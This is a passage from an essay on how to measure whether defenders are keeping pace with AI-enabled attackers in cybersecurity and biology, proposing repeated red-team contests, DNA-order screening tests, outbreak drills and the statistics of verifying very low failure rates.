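"The balance between attack and defence" can refer to several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the amount of damage, the difficulty of attacking, and the incentive to attack, among others. It argues that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for deciding what to build. But testing the time-of-perils view, which predicts that risk will become very low, requires measuring how well defenders are doing, not just whether their tools have improved.

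In cybersecurity, researchers could give the newest AI to both attackers and defenders and repeat the contest with each generation of models. If attackers broke into a smaller share of well-defended networks each time, defence would be gaining. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would make this comparison possible. Researchers would also need to measure how long ordinary organisations take to install security patches, because whether protection keeps up depends more on typical organisations, such as the average hospital, than on the best-protected ones.

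In biology, testers could place harmless imitations of suspicious DNA orders and count how many suppliers filled them. Public health agencies could hold surprise drills to measure how long a simulated outbreak goes undetected and how soon they could deliver protective equipment and vaccines. Engineers could measure how much air-cleaning systems reduce infections in schools and hospitals. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues would help more if researchers repeated them with each new generation of AI, included trained biologists, and recruited enough people to detect a doubling of the success rate.

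Very high levels of protection are hard to verify. If a defence stops 300 independent test attacks in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that it lets through less than 1 percent of similar attacks. In the first row of the earlier table, lasting safety requires a defence that lets through less than 0.01 percent. Testers would need about 30,000 successes in a row to be equally confident of that. Real attackers would also try methods that the testers had not thought of.
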